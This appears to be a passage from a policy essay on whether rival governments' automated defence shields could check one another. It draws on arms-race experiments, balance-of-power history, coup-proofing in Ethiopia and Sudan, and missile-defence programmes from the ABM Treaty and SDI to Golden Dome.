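Players who make only one decision cannot build trust or enter an arms race. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had two players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, either could disable the other, who then lost all earnings so far, most later earnings and the power to strike back. They compared four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. In a later paper, Abbink reported that fear had led up to 80% of the players to strike.

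The later paper, *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), adds weapons to the game, which brings it closer to the problem of shields. Abbink, Dong and Huang paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. In any round, a player could pay $1.50 to strike.

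The result of a strike depended on which player had more rockets. A player with more rockets could ruin the other and remain unharmed. A player with fewer who struck ruined only himself, and if the numbers were equal, a strike ruined both. A ruined player lost all previous lottery earnings and 90% of later ones. Nobody could make money directly by striking, and players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket.

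| Version of the game | Pairs in which somebody struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Both start with none and cannot see each other's | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and both can see | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, both can see, and they can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, the threat of retaliation deterred every player from striking while both players in a pair had the same number of rockets. Twelve pairs kept the peace by buying a rocket in every round, which cost each player $12. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as one player led by one rocket.

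Not all of these strikes came from fear. Three of the 13 took place in the last round, when the attacker already had more rockets and had no later rounds to protect. A strike also cost less than two more rockets, so a player who expected a long arms race could save money by striking. The reasons for buying rockets are clearer. In the first two versions, 82% of buyers said they wanted protection from being disabled, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to disable somebody.

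The size of the lead also mattered. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes happened while the gap was still only half a rocket. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A leader could lose a half-rocket advantage in one round, while a larger one gave the leader time to see the other player catching up and respond. By this reasoning, the most dangerous moment for A and B would be when A was slightly ahead and B was about to overtake it.

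But the peace between players of very unequal strength is a poor model for shields. The leader in the game could not take anything from the weaker player, whereas a shield's controller with an equally secure lead could seize territory or kill its own dissidents.

The results for hidden rockets weaken the case for having controllers inspect one another. In 16 of those pairs, one player had more rockets than the other at some point, but neither player struck. All three strikes were between players with equal numbers, so each strike ruined both players, and one player later said the strike had been a mistake. Players who could see the other side's rockets knew when a strike would be safe.

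Inspection could do the same for A by showing it that B had fallen behind. But secrecy also has drawbacks. The students who could not see each other's rockets spent as much on them as those who could, and real governments also have spies. If A does not know that B and C together can stop it, their strength may not deter it. A compromise might be to let inspectors examine how a shield chooses its targets without showing them where all its interceptors are.

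None of these strike games had a third player who could punish the attacker, so they test the fear that overlapping shields may create but not the restraint that C is supposed to provide. Adding such a player to the rocket game would be fairly easy, and the results would bear more directly on mutual checking than those of the two-player versions.

### Trade, talk and shifting power

Trade reduced attacks substantially. In the fourth version of the rocket game, the players had a minute in each round to agree on how to divide $7. If they failed to agree, each received only the lottery earnings. A strike ended all future trade, so it now cost the attacker much more than $1.50. Pairs that never fought split the money equally 89% of the time, and having more rockets gave a player little or no advantage in bargaining.

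The players still spent about as much on rockets as they did without trade. Abbink and colleagues noted that the historical evidence is mixed, since the Cold War blocs traded little and avoided a direct war, while European powers that traded heavily went to war in 1914. Trade among A, B and C might help keep them from fighting, but it could also make it easier for A to win C over.

Talking can help even when nobody is bound by what they say. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a model of an arms race by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström. Each player knows how much he wants to arm but not how much the other does. Under certain conditions, the model's only equilibrium without communication is one where both players arm. If they can exchange messages first, there is another equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens.

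Khan found that players who could communicate chose to arm less often. If most players want peace as long as the other player does too, a message can give them enough confidence to hold back. It would do less to protect B against an A that wanted to attack, because an aggressor can make the same promises as a peaceful government.

C might also make matters worse by warning B about A, or an extremist group might do so on purpose. Khan therefore tested whether a third party's recommendation could provoke players into aggression. In some versions more players chose the aggressive option, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A neighbouring government might still have more influence than a stranger in a laboratory.

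*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment with a different game, which more closely resembles the months when A's shield works and B's is still unfinished. A rising power offers to share something with a declining one, which can accept or fight. If the declining power accepts, the two bargain again later, when the rising power would be more likely to win a war. The declining power may therefore want to fight early, while its own chance of winning is higher.

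Players in that game fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. These results support upgrading shields together in small steps, with locks that would stop B from using a new advantage at once. Communication and repeated dealings also reduced wars. A and B would deal with each other repeatedly, but if one attack could permanently destroy a shield, they might not get another chance to repair relations.

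Communication also takes time. Almost everyone who struck in the 2013 button game did so within the first second. A shield might have to react almost as fast, so its controllers could not count on a telephone call during an alarm and would need to reach their understandings beforehand.

### Fear inside a government

The students in the button game decided alone, whereas a government's leaders usually consult advisers. Kertzer, a political scientist, helped run a large experiment on how groups judge an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. If cabinets behave the same way, B might have to make a larger concession to reassure A's government than theory suggests. For example, scrapping some interceptors might have little effect on ministers who had already agreed that B was determined to fight.

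*The Damocles Delusion* reports an experiment in the United States in which rising power led people to perceive more threat than declining power did. It also finds that in American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, a stronger sense of American power went together with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents alone can't show that power caused the fear, but the experiment supports that explanation. A controller with 40% of the total strength might therefore be more afraid of its neighbours than they are of each other.

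Herz hoped that leaders who understood the security dilemma could soften it. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested a version of this idea with survey experiments in China and the United States that encouraged people to consider the other side's point of view. The effect could go in either direction, depending on what people already believed. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also questions whether taking the other side's perspective is a good remedy for misperception.

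The button game suggests one reason why imagining the other side's position might backfire. Suppose a minister in B's government does this and realises that A is frightened. She may conclude that A means no harm and can be reassured. But a frightened A is also more likely to strike first, so she may raise her estimate of *p* and recommend striking before A does. Whether her insight makes peace more likely could depend on whether B still has time to reassure A.

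Governments also have far more to lose than a student with 1,500 yen. This could make them more cautious about starting a war, but it also makes being struck first much worse, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger. With an automated shield, a minister might not press a button during a crisis, because much of the decision lies in the rules that the shield's controller approves beforehand, including how much evidence of an attack it needs before it fires. The controllers could spend months discussing those rules with one another, while the students had a minute at most and could not speak to the person at the other screen.

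## The historical record of balanced states and divided armed forces

The strike games had no third player, so they can't show whether C would help B against A. States have faced that decision for thousands of years. Some rulers have tried something close to mutual checking at home, by keeping several armed forces that can stop one another. Neither record involves automated weapons, but both show what armed parties do when they could lose everything.

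### How often one state came to dominate

Waltz believed that states restore a balance of power in every century we know about, but he derived this from Europe and the global system that grew out of it. A theory should be tested on cases other than the ones that suggested it, so Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth collected eight studies from outside modern Europe in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

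They counted a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, even if some neighbours stayed free. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. If C joined A, the strongest state, over an old border dispute with B, that would count as siding with the strongest, even if C saw B as the threat.

In these cases one state repeatedly came to dominate. Eight cases could mislead, since historians know much more about famous empires than about quiet balances. The book also used a larger dataset, and *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) summarises the result. Across more than forty state systems and 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was unusual in never having had a single dominant power. Nexon's *The Balance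 of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and also found strong evidence against the idea that balance is the normal condition.

"About equally common" doesn't show how long a balance lasts, which matters more for shields. People would need protection for as long as somebody could make the weapons, perhaps for centuries. If a balance had a 5% chance of collapsing in each decade (an invented figure), it would have a 60% chance of lasting a century and a 36% chance of lasting two.

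### Why balancing failed

States often tried to balance, but they were tempted to leave the fighting to others and disagreed about which power was the main threat. Kaufman and colleagues note that where several states hope to dominate, an alliance that stops one can make it easier for another to succeed.

A weaker state could instead copy what made its rival strong. But building a better army or tax system usually takes power from someone at home, who then resists the change. B's air force might similarly oppose losing its budget to an automated shield, even after seeing A's shield work well.

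In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui compares the Chinese states of 656–221 BC with the European states of AD 1495–1815. Both groups fought constantly and formed alliances against the strongest state, yet Qin conquered all its Chinese rivals. Hui argues that balance-of-power theorists study how the weak resist but neglect how the strong can respond. A state that wants to dominate can divide its opponents, deceive them and reform its own government so that it can raise larger armies and hold what it conquers. States tried to balance in both regions, so *Balancing in Ancient China* likewise attributes the different outcomes to Qin's strategies.

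Qin's last conquest, of Qi, went much as a pessimist about controller C would predict. Qi lay furthest from Qin and stayed out while Qin conquered the other five states. It then fell in 221 BC with hardly a battle. The ancient historian Sima Qian wrote that Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister, who advised his king against helping the others.

Conquest also made further conquest easier, because Qin could tax and conscript the people it had conquered. Whether this would happen with shields depends on whether a captured shield still works. Take five equal shields, and suppose again that stopping a rogue takes one and a half times its strength. If A captures two shields intact, it has 60% of the total strength and the remaining two can't stop it. If the two shields destroy themselves on capture, A still has only its own, and the remaining two have twice its strength. This is a strong reason to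 make shields useless to anyone who seizes them, though a self-destruct mechanism would also give hackers something to attack.

Dominant states did not always take over their neighbours. Chinese emperors mostly left Korea, Vietnam and Japan unconquered and received tribute from them. Oxford University Press' summary suggests that dominance lasts when other states see it as legitimate, when common institutions support it and when the dominant state doesn't overreach. Life under such a power may be tolerable, but the smaller states then depend on its restraint for their safety. Separate defence systems are supposed to avoid that dependence.

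### Why modern Europe was different

One reply is that modern governments resemble those of modern Europe more than that of ancient Assyria. Europe's balance of power survived several attempts to overturn it, including Napoleon's and Hitler's, but it is unclear whether the conditions that preserved it would also hold for overlapping defence systems.

One condition was that new powers kept entering the system. Russia and the United States, both on the edge of the European system, joined coalitions against states at its centre. If shields already covered the whole world, states would have no outside power left to call on. States in a regional system might have one, but an outsider strong enough to rescue B from A could also threaten B.

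European rulers also approved of the balance of power as a principle, which helped them justify wars to preserve it. In Hui's account, they were slower than Qin to build strong administrations. They often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices, which helped them fight the next war but left them less able to hold large conquests. An automated shield needs few soldiers or officials, so its controller might find it easier to hold conquered territory than Napoleon did.

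Whether states balanced against a leading power also depended on the kind of threat it posed. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compared alliances in Europe with alliances in the global maritime system over five centuries. States frequently joined forces against the leading land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. Coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when power at sea was more concentrated, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than other great powers' territory.

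Shields with overlapping coverage can reach into one another's territory, so in that respect they resemble armies more than navies. But if a controller had only used its shield to protect trade and stop terrorists, its neighbours might see it as a sea power. They could let it grow, or pay to join it, until it had more than 40% of the total strength and they could no longer stop it if its government changed.

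Even Europe's balance of power protected the great powers better than other states. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, each taking a share partly to keep the others from gaining on it, until Poland no longer existed. The balance succeeded in those years only if success means that no single state came to dominate Europe.

### Several armies under one ruler

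Counterbalancing is the closest equivalent within a state to overlapping defence systems. A ruler who fears a coup keeps a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the regular army's chain of command, so that no single commander can seize power unopposed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed.

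James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), an early study of how such systems operate, examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers had survived for decades in a region with many coups. These rulers built armed forces parallel to the regular ones, and security agencies with overlapping responsibilities that watched everyone, including one another. But they also gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own sect and paid their soldiers well, so the three cases can't show how much the parallel forces contributed to their survival.

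In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003), Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer used statistics from many countries and separated a country's underlying risk of a coup from the events that trigger one. They argued that the risk is highest where civil society is weak, the government lacks legitimacy and coups have occurred recently, and that rulers at high risk are more likely to divide their forces. Simply comparing coup rates in countries with divided and unified forces is therefore misleading, since countries with several armies may have many coups because rulers who already feared a coup created those armies.

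Political scientist Erica De Bruin collected data on individual security forces from 1960 to 2010. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines these data with sixteen case studies and measures coup attempts and successes separately. Counterbalancing made an attempt less likely to succeed but was not associated with fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Her later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020), offers a reason, arguing that a second force causes resentment in the regular army, which can provoke the coup the force was supposed to prevent. The book uses data from 100 countries, according to the interview podcast New Books Network.

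The rise in the first year looks like the problem that arises when one shield is finished before the others. Officers who expect the new guard to be strong in two years have reason to act now. Part of the rise may come from rulers creating guards when they already expect trouble, so the guards' own effect could be smaller. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators split their forces despite the risk that the army will retaliate, and builds on findings that timing is essential. A failed coup would be an obvious opportunity, because the officers most likely to object may be dead or in prison.

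De Bruin also tested whether coup attempts fail because a second force resists or because plotters struggle to coordinate commanders who report to different people. She found that resistance was the main cause. A guard that owes its pay and privileges to the president has a reason to fight back, since it can expect to lose both under a new ruler. For shields, this suggests that B and C will resist A if they would lose by A's victory, and that extra links in the chain of command would do less to stop A.

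A second force's failure to reduce the number of attempts matters more for shields than for presidents. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that without a second force there are ten coup attempts and five succeed, while with one there are twelve and four succeed. The president is safer because fewer coups succeed, but failed attempts rise from five to eight. Let *f* be the harm done by a failed attempt as a fraction of the harm done by a successful one. Total harm is 5 + 5*f* without the second force and 4 + 8*f* with it, so the second force increases total harm if *f* is above one third. A failed coup may kill a few dozen people in a capital, whereas a failed attack by a rogue shield could destroy a city before the other shields stopped it.

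### Ethiopia's bodyguard in 1960

Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia kept an Imperial Bodyguard separate from the regular army. In December 1960, while he was visiting Brazil, the guard's commander, Mengistu Neway, and his brother seized the capital, took ministers and nobles hostage and had the crown prince read a statement on the radio. The army and air force stayed loyal to the emperor, attacked the rebels with tanks and aircraft, and retook the city within days. The rebels shot most of their hostages as they were losing, and hundreds of people died in the coup attempt.

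This is mutual checking more or less as its supporters describe it. The guard, which was supposed to protect the emperor, went rogue, and the army it was supposed to offset put it down. Nobody had needed to know beforehand which force was trustworthy. But the check worked only after the attack had begun, which was too late for the victims.

Even with the emperor away, a loyal officer could tell whom to obey and could expect other officers to reach the same conclusion, because the emperor was alive, free and on his way home, and the head of the Ethiopian church had condemned the rebels.

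The check lasted until 1974, when members of the army, the police and the bodyguard formed a joint committee and deposed the emperor. Every armed force was represented on the committee, so none was left outside to stop it.

### Sudan's two armies

Omar al-Bashir, who took power in Sudan in a military coup in 1989, had good reason to fear another. In 2003 his government armed militias to fight a rebellion in the western region of Darfur, where they became notorious for killing civilians. In 2013 the government organised many of these fighters into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), commanded by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The RSF first answered to the intelligence service. A 2017 law made it nominally part of the armed forces, but it kept its own commander and a direct link to the president. Bashir used it to fight rebels and to protect himself against his own generals.

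Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, had relied on the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) to protect him from the army, but when the army removed him in April 2019 after months of mass protests, the RSF joined in. In 2021 the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, together overthrew the joint military-civilian government. The two forces colluded in both coups when they could have checked each other, so the lack of fighting between them in those years is not evidence that mutual checking worked.

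By then the RSF no longer depended on anyone else for its pay. allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025* describes the RSF's extensive interests in gold, livestock, banking and construction. The force had the financial independence that Madison wanted for each branch of government, and could resist its government and the army with equal ease.

The final quarrel was about merging the two forces. A draft political settlement of December 2022 required the RSF to become part of the army. The army wanted the merger completed in about two years and the RSF wanted about ten, and they disagreed over who would command whom in the meantime. An early merger would have deprived Dagalo of the separate force that kept him safe, while a ten-year delay would have left Burhan beside a rival who could use the time to grow stronger.

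In the days before the war, the RSF moved troops close to an air base at Merowe, in the north, where Egyptian military aircraft were stationed. The army called the movement unauthorised and warned of a clash. RSF commanders could have been preparing an attack, or trying to stop the aircraft from being used against them. The movement would have looked the same either way, just as A's interceptors look the same to B's sensors when they approach the laboratory, whatever their purpose. Both forces had troops throughout Khartoum, where fighting broke out on 15 April 2023. Each accused the other of shooting first.

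The army retook the capital in 2025, but that October the RSF captured El Fasher, the last major city in Darfur outside its control. In November the RSF announced a unilateral three-month truce. According to TRT World's *Sudan's paramilitary RSF declares unilateral three-month 'humanitarian truce'*, Dagalo also accepted monitors, but said that future politics must exclude certain groups, including the army. Those terms were unlikely to reassure the generals.

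In August 2026 mediators were still trying to arrange a 90-day truce. Africanews' *U.S.-brokered peace efforts for Sudan encounter new obstacles* (2026) reports that the army insisted on the RSF withdrawing from the cities first, which the RSF called surrender. Each side's position makes sense if it expects to be attacked as soon as it is weaker. Dagalo also had a personal reason to refuse, because a court had sentenced him to death in absentia. The war had killed tens of thousands of people by then, and the United Nations estimated that 33.7 million would need aid that year.

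Neither side in Sudan's war was close to winning in late November 2026. *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) describes slow gains by the RSF in the south-east and by the army in the west. The army claimed to have destroyed 150 combat vehicles in a week, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), but this had not been independently confirmed. *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the RSF's political arm was asking five international bodies to stay neutral and said they had agreed to visit Nyala, a city in Darfur. Observers quoted by allAfrica had already warned of de facto partition.

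Outside support has probably prolonged the war in Sudan. Egypt and Turkey have backed the army politically, and observers have repeatedly accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which it denies. In balance-of-power theory, helping the weaker side is part of restoring the balance. In Sudan, outside help may have kept either force from dominating, but the fighting has continued among civilians for more than three years.

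### What changes without a ruler

A, B and C would have no ruler above them, whereas the armies in De Bruin's data had one, at least until he was overthrown. Sudan in 2023 resembles the shields more than Ethiopia in 1960 does, because Burhan, though nominally Dagalo's superior, led one of the two forces himself.

| | Ethiopia, 1960 | Sudan, 2023 | Overlapping shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority above the forces | The emperor | None that both obeyed | None |
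| Who could say which side was the rebel | The emperor and the church | Nobody both sides accepted | Nobody, unless the controllers agree on a judge |
| What the forces could fight over | Control of the state | Control of the state | Mainly safety, since each controller already has its own state |
| Who could reward resistance | The emperor | Each side's own commander and foreign backers | Each controller's own government |

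A ruler helps one armed force check another by ordering it to act and promoting the officers who obey. He also makes clear who the rebel is, which may matter more. When A's interceptors approach the laboratory, C's government has no emperor who could settle by broadcast whether A or B is in the wrong.

These cases overstate the danger of shields in other ways too. Burhan and Dagalo were competing for the same capital, treasury and presidency, whereas A, B and C would each have their own. A controller content with its own territory would have no presidency to win by attacking, so its main reason to fight would be fear. A ruler can also cause trouble by favouring one force, cutting another's budget or suddenly creating a third, and De Bruin's figures suggest that a new force is dangerous in its first year. Separate governments could agree on a schedule before any of them deployed a shield.

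On balance, the lack of a common ruler probably counts against the shields. Even with a ruler to organise the resistance, counterbalancing had no measured effect on the number of coup attempts, and its success in defeating them depended on soldiers having someone to be loyal to. Sudan's two forces coexisted under Bashir for about six years without a war, then went to war four years after they removed him. Sudan is one country with many other troubles, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the long record of states without a common ruler is hardly more encouraging.

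Controllers could replace part of what a ruler provides by agreeing in advance on a body with its own inspectors. If it found that a shield had gone rogue, the other controllers would be obliged to act. The body would not need weapons, since the church in Addis Ababa had none, but it would need enough standing for C's government to believe that B's government would follow its ruling. A would have a strong reason to try to bribe it.

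## The record of missile defences built by rivals

Missile defences are the closest thing to active shields that rival governments have built. They detect an attack, track it and fire interceptors within minutes, and no common authority commands them. But each one protects its owner against other states' missiles, and no government has built one to stop another government from abusing its own shield. Their history therefore shows how governments react when a rival builds a defence, but not whether shields can check one another.

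### Why a leaky shield alarms a rival

Suppose A and B each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and A builds a shield that can stop 80. The shield barely weakens a full attack by B, because 920 warheads still get through. But if A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's warheads on the ground, B has only 100 left to fire back. The shield stops 80 of those, and 20 land. Strategists call this weakened reply "ragged retaliation", and B's planners have to judge A's shield by how well it would stop that reply.

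Twenty warheads might still deter A. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in November 2026, "You only need about ten." But B can't rely on twenty getting through, because a small improvement on A's side would leave it with none. If A's first strike destroyed 92% of B's warheads instead of 90%, the shield could stop all 80 that were left.

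To get 100 warheads through again, B needs 180 to survive the first strike. It could build 800 more warheads, or it could hide its existing ones better, so that 18% survive instead of 10%. Hiding them better would add little to the threat A faces, but building 800 more would nearly double the number B could launch if it struck first, and A might respond with more interceptors.

### The 1972 treaty and Reagan's alternative

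In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and two years later they reduced this to one site each. The limits preserved the fear of retaliation and spared both sides from needing extra missiles to overcome a shield. The treaty also allowed field testing only of fixed, land-based defences, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained to the US Congress in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985).

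In a speech on 23 March 1983, reprinted in *From the Archive* (2023), President Ronald Reagan said that the Soviets could now destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) the next year.

His officials described a plan in four steps. Researchers would look for defences that cost less than the weapons needed to get past them. A later government would decide in the 1990s whether to develop them. The two superpowers would then negotiate a joint deployment while cutting their missiles, until neither could destroy the other's society. If the Soviet Union refused to negotiate, the United States would go ahead anyway.

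Soviet officials said the planned American missile shield would help the United States strike first. *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that supported the programme, replied that nuclear weapons could burn cities far better than any defensive laser. That is true, but it doesn't address the fear that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop a weakened Soviet retaliation.

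Reagan also offered to share the technology. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said he couldn't take it seriously, since the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. The offer resembles the proposal that all controllers deploy their shields simultaneously, and it shows how much trust such a proposal needs. The country that is ahead must hand over its most valuable military technology, and the country that is behind must believe that it has received all of it. The recipient can also study a working shield for weaknesses that the giver's shield would share.

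Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said a missile defence should be deployed only if it worked, could survive attack, and cost less to add to than the additions would cost to overcome. Otherwise, he warned, the other side would build more missiles and countermeasures instead of turning to defence. The last condition is Jervis's point about the relative cost of attack and defence, but officials had to apply it to equipment that didn't exist. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) reported that nobody knew how to calculate the ratio between the two costs, let alone demonstrate it to the Soviets.

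### Two shields in the same orbits

By 1987, SDI's managers were planning a first system with hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets to hit Soviet missiles as they rose. Congress had asked whether such a system could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. In a 1988 report, the Office of Technology Assessment found that neither the programme nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had similar defences in space. They had assumed that American technology would stay ahead. The office warned that two such systems could put "a high premium on striking first at the other side's defenses".

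Part of the reason is that a weapon able to hit a missile can usually hit a satellite too. A satellite follows a predictable path for years, while a missile gives the defender only minutes, so most of these weapons would be useful against satellites before they were good enough for missile defence. Supporters of SDI agreed about the overlap. The Heritage Foundation's *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival* opposed a ban on anti-satellite weapons because any missile defence would inevitably be an anti-satellite weapon too. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with an interceptor designed for missile defence.

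B therefore doesn't need a finished shield to threaten A's. It could fire at A's satellites while A is still launching them, when there are too few to protect one another, and perhaps prevent A from completing the system. According to the 1988 report, the Soviets could have many ground-launched nuclear weapons for this purpose by the mid-1990s.

If both sides did finish, the Office of Technology Assessment thought a fight between two shields armed with lasers or particle beams would at best disable both, leaving the two countries as exposed to nuclear weapons as before. At worst, the side that fired first would disable its rival's shield and keep its own, and could then blackmail the loser. Fear of the second outcome could tempt either government to fire first.

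SDI's designers proposed protecting satellites with "keep-out zones", which foreign spacecraft could not enter. The zones were meant partly to guard against space mines, satellites that would follow a target closely and explode on command. But a zone works only if its owner controls that part of space, and neither superpower was likely to concede such control to the other. The idea would suit A, B and C even less, because a zone that protected A's shield from B would also prevent B from stopping that shield.

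Doubts about software could make both sides feel less safe. According to the 1988 report, there was a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90% of its performance, the first time it was used in a war. SDI officials disagreed and pointed out that the armed forces had fielded other weapons without testing the complete system. A cautious planner in either country would assume that his own shield might fail and that the enemy's might work, so he would gain little confidence from his own and still build weapons to overcome the enemy's.

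In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Charles Glaser went further and supposed that the technology worked perfectly. He doubted that two superpowers with perfect defences would be safer than two that could destroy each other. A discovery that let one side deliver 50 more warheads would hardly matter if each could already deliver 3,000, but if neither could deliver any, it would let its owner destroy 50 cities without suffering a nuclear reply. Both governments would have a strong reason to look for such a discovery and to suspect that the other had made one. Glaser also thought that leaders who no longer feared nuclear destruction might be readier to fight a conventional war.

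His argument suggests that shields would be most dangerous to each other when each controller depended on its shield being impenetrable.

### The case for a managed move to defence

People who favoured missile defence thought governments could manage these dangers. Gregory Canavan, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought in *SDI* that the first deployments should be affordable, and he argued that effective defences would encourage both sides to reduce their missiles. A government has little reason to keep paying for missiles that can't reach their targets. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed in 1985 that a race in defences alone might wind down by itself once both sides felt protected. It added that if the two governments agreed to cut their missiles, defences wouldn't have to be cheaper than missiles, because they would have fewer to stop.

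The earlier example shows why this plan is attractive and why it is dangerous partway through. Suppose each side now has a shield that can stop 80 warheads. A first strike destroys 90% of the victim's warheads unless the victim's shield stops the entire attack.

| Warheads on each side | Warheads landing on the side that strikes first | Warheads landing on the side struck first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 120 | 1,920 |
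| 1,000 | 20 | 920 |
| 500 | 0 | 420 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

With 80 warheads each, both countries are safe without either having to improve its shield. But to get there from 1,000, they must pass through a stage in which the side that strikes first escapes unharmed. On these assumptions, that stage runs from 800 warheads down to just above 80. The 1985 study described it as the unstable part of the transition, which could last many years, long enough for a serious crisis to occur.

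The two sides could shorten the dangerous stage by protecting their missiles before reducing their number. If half the victim's warheads survived a first strike instead of a tenth, an attacker would escape unharmed only at 160 warheads or fewer. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly suggested an intermediate stage in which defences protected military targets but left cities vulnerable.

Protecting missiles is also easier than protecting cities, because a government can accept losing some of them. The 1988 report gave an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with half the targets facing one warhead each and half facing three. If the defender has 1,000 perfect interceptors and assigns them to warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first defends the targets facing a single warhead, it saves all 500, and the remaining 500 interceptors save another 166. This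 protects two-thirds of the targets while stopping only half the warheads. In practice, the defender would also have to tell warheads from decoys, which nobody had shown to be possible.

A rival might not believe that such a defence would stay limited. The 1985 study warned that unless an American system was unmistakably designed to protect missile silos, the Soviets might see it as the beginning of a national shield and respond accordingly.

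Negotiators could reduce some of these dangers. According to the 1988 report, two space-based systems might coexist if the governments agreed on precisely balanced deployments and on rules to keep both systems safe, and if each could verify that the other complied. The report left open whether such an agreement was feasible. Automation might also help a little, since leaders must decide how a defence should respond before it can be programmed, as the 1985 study noted, but they can't foresee every situation.

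The nuclear example suggests that A, B and C should make each shield hard to disable before any shield becomes good at blocking the others' response. That would reduce the fear of a first strike, but it wouldn't help them stop abuses in one another's territory.

### Golden Dome and the end of the treaty

The treaty ended before any such transition began. The United States withdrew in June 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller hostile states, and built a ground-based system that now has 44 interceptors. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger defence, since named Golden Dome, against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. It would revive the idea of weapons in orbit. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, notes that the constellation it would need does not yet exist.

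The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, announced a narrower first goal in September 2026. He plans to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against a limited attack by a "rogue nation" and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new sensors and lasers or similar weapons.

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ widely, partly because they cover different systems and periods. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein expected to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order, but the Pentagon had refused to brief the office on the design. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026,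 according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

The space-based interceptors are the least certain part. In August Guetlein said that twelve companies had passed ground tests and that flight tests would begin in 2027. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Pentagon had dropped several of them, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition. The budget office put the cost of the interceptors alone at more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said that he won't build them if they are unaffordable. The Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January, have also questioned the programme's cost and the need for it.

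War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that the United States has no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Some experts want to defend against smaller attacks, including a coercive strike with about 60 warheads, an unauthorised launch of about 100 from a Russian submarine, and a ragged retaliation after a US first strike. A shield built for the first two would be about the right size for the third, so Russian and Chinese planners can't treat a limited defence as harmless. According to the article, the current system probably couldn't reliably stop more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years, but a new missile may have to remain useful for decades, well beyond that period.

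The first stage of Golden Dome need not be destabilising, because a president who expects to survive a surprise attack has less reason to launch at the first alarm. But the stated goal of the January 2025 executive order is a national shield, so Russia and China have good reason to prepare for the second stage as well.

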